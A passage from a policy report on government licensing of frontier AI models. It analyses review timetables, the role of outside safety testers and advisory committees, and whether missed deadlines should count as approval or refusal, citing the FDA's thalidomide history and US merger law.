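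|---|---|---|---|
| Check that the application is complete | – | 2 | 1–2 |
| Staff tests | Completeness check | 14 | 3–16 |
| Outside testers attack the safeguards | Completeness check | 20 | 3–22 |
| Committee reads the developer's evidence | Completeness check | 10 | 3–12 |
| Staff and commissioners draft objections | Staff tests | 5 | 17–21 |
| Committee writes its opinion | Both sets of tests and its own reading | 4 | 23–26 |
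| Commissioners finish reasons and dissents | Committee's opinion and draft objections | 3 | 27–29 |
| Vote and publication | Reasons and dissents | 1 | 30 |

These steps would take 59 days if done one after another, but they take 30 in parallel. The outside tests determine the total time because the committee can't finish its opinion without them. Every extra day of outside testing delays the licence by a day, while the staff could spend five more days on their own tests without delaying it.

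The committee's review and the commissioners' dissents add little delay here. Abolishing the committee would save four days, and banning dissents would save no time because commissioners draft their objections while the outside testers are still working and finish them while the majority writes its reasons. Dissents would add five days if nobody could start drafting until the committee had reported.

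Outside testers could also start before the developer applies. OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that companies stay free to share models with independent testers before or during a government evaluation. If the testers began six days early, the decision would come on day 25. Starting even earlier would save no more time, because the staff tests and the objections that follow them would then determine the total time.

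The timetable fits exactly into 30 days and leaves 15 spare in a 45-day period. To meet a 21-day deadline, the authority would have to cut the staff tests from 14 days to 10 and the outside tests from 20 to 11. It could still hold every meeting and vote on time, but its members would know much less about the model. A legislature that wants faster decisions would do better to pay for more testers than to remove the committee, provided the testers can divide the work.

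A developer can also disrupt the schedule by taking a week to answer a question or by changing the model during the review. The authority should stop the clock while it waits for an answer, as European drug regulators do. If the developer changes the model, the authority should repeat the tests that the change affects.

### When the deadline passes

Some reviews will run late, and the statute has to determine what happens then. OpenAI's proposal would let the developer release its model without penalty if the government didn't finish evaluating it in time. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a think tank's line-by-line critique, objects that such a rule binds developers least when the evaluators are most overloaded. Under OpenAI's plan the evaluators couldn't block a release anyway, so the public would lose only their findings if they missed the deadline. If a licensing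 system used the same rule, a developer could release a model before the authority had decided whether to license it.

Under a 1938 US law, a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. When the maker of thalidomide applied in September 1960, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly found the application incomplete and asked for more evidence, and each request restarted the 60 days. She was still asking for evidence when the drug's link to birth defects emerged in Europe late the following year. A less stubborn or busier reviewer might have let the 60 days run out. In 1962 Congress began requiring FDA approval before any new drug could be sold.

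Automatic approval puts pressure on an authority to hire enough people and finish on time, but it also gives a developer a reason to submit a huge, confusing application. Automatic refusal removes that incentive but lets the authority reject an application by ignoring it, without giving reasons that a court could review. A legislature could reduce this problem by treating silence as a refusal that the developer can challenge at once. US law similarly lets someone with an injury claim against the government treat six months of silence as a denial and sue.

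With a reasoned extension, the authority gets more time only if it publishes which test is unfinished, why, and when the test will end. Suppose it misses the deadline on 20 applications, two of them for unsafe models. Automatic approval would release both unsafe models, and automatic refusal would block all 18 safe ones. A 15-day extension would delay the safe models by 15 days each, or about 39 weeks in total. If the authority then decides as accurately as the one with an advisory committee in the first example, it will license an average of 0.2 unsafe models and refuse an average of 1.2 safe ones. The late applications may also be the difficult ones and include a larger share of unsafe models than the rest, which would make automatic approval even worse.

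An authority that can extend a deadline once will be tempted to extend it again. Khan suggests a time-limited extension, and the limit matters as much as the reasons for extending. A commission could allow itself one extension of 15 days by majority vote and a second only with four votes out of five, after which it would have to vote on the licence. If the tests were still unfinished, the members would decide on the evidence they had, and any member who thought it insufficient could vote to refuse the licence and explain why.

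Under US merger law, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. They may then go ahead unless officials have formally demanded more information, which extends the wait. This automatic permission is tolerable because the government can still sue to break up the merged company later. The same rule would suit a modest update to a hosted model, because one officer could suspend it within hours. When a developer applies to publish a model's weights, a missed deadline should never count as permission, however many extensions the authority has used.
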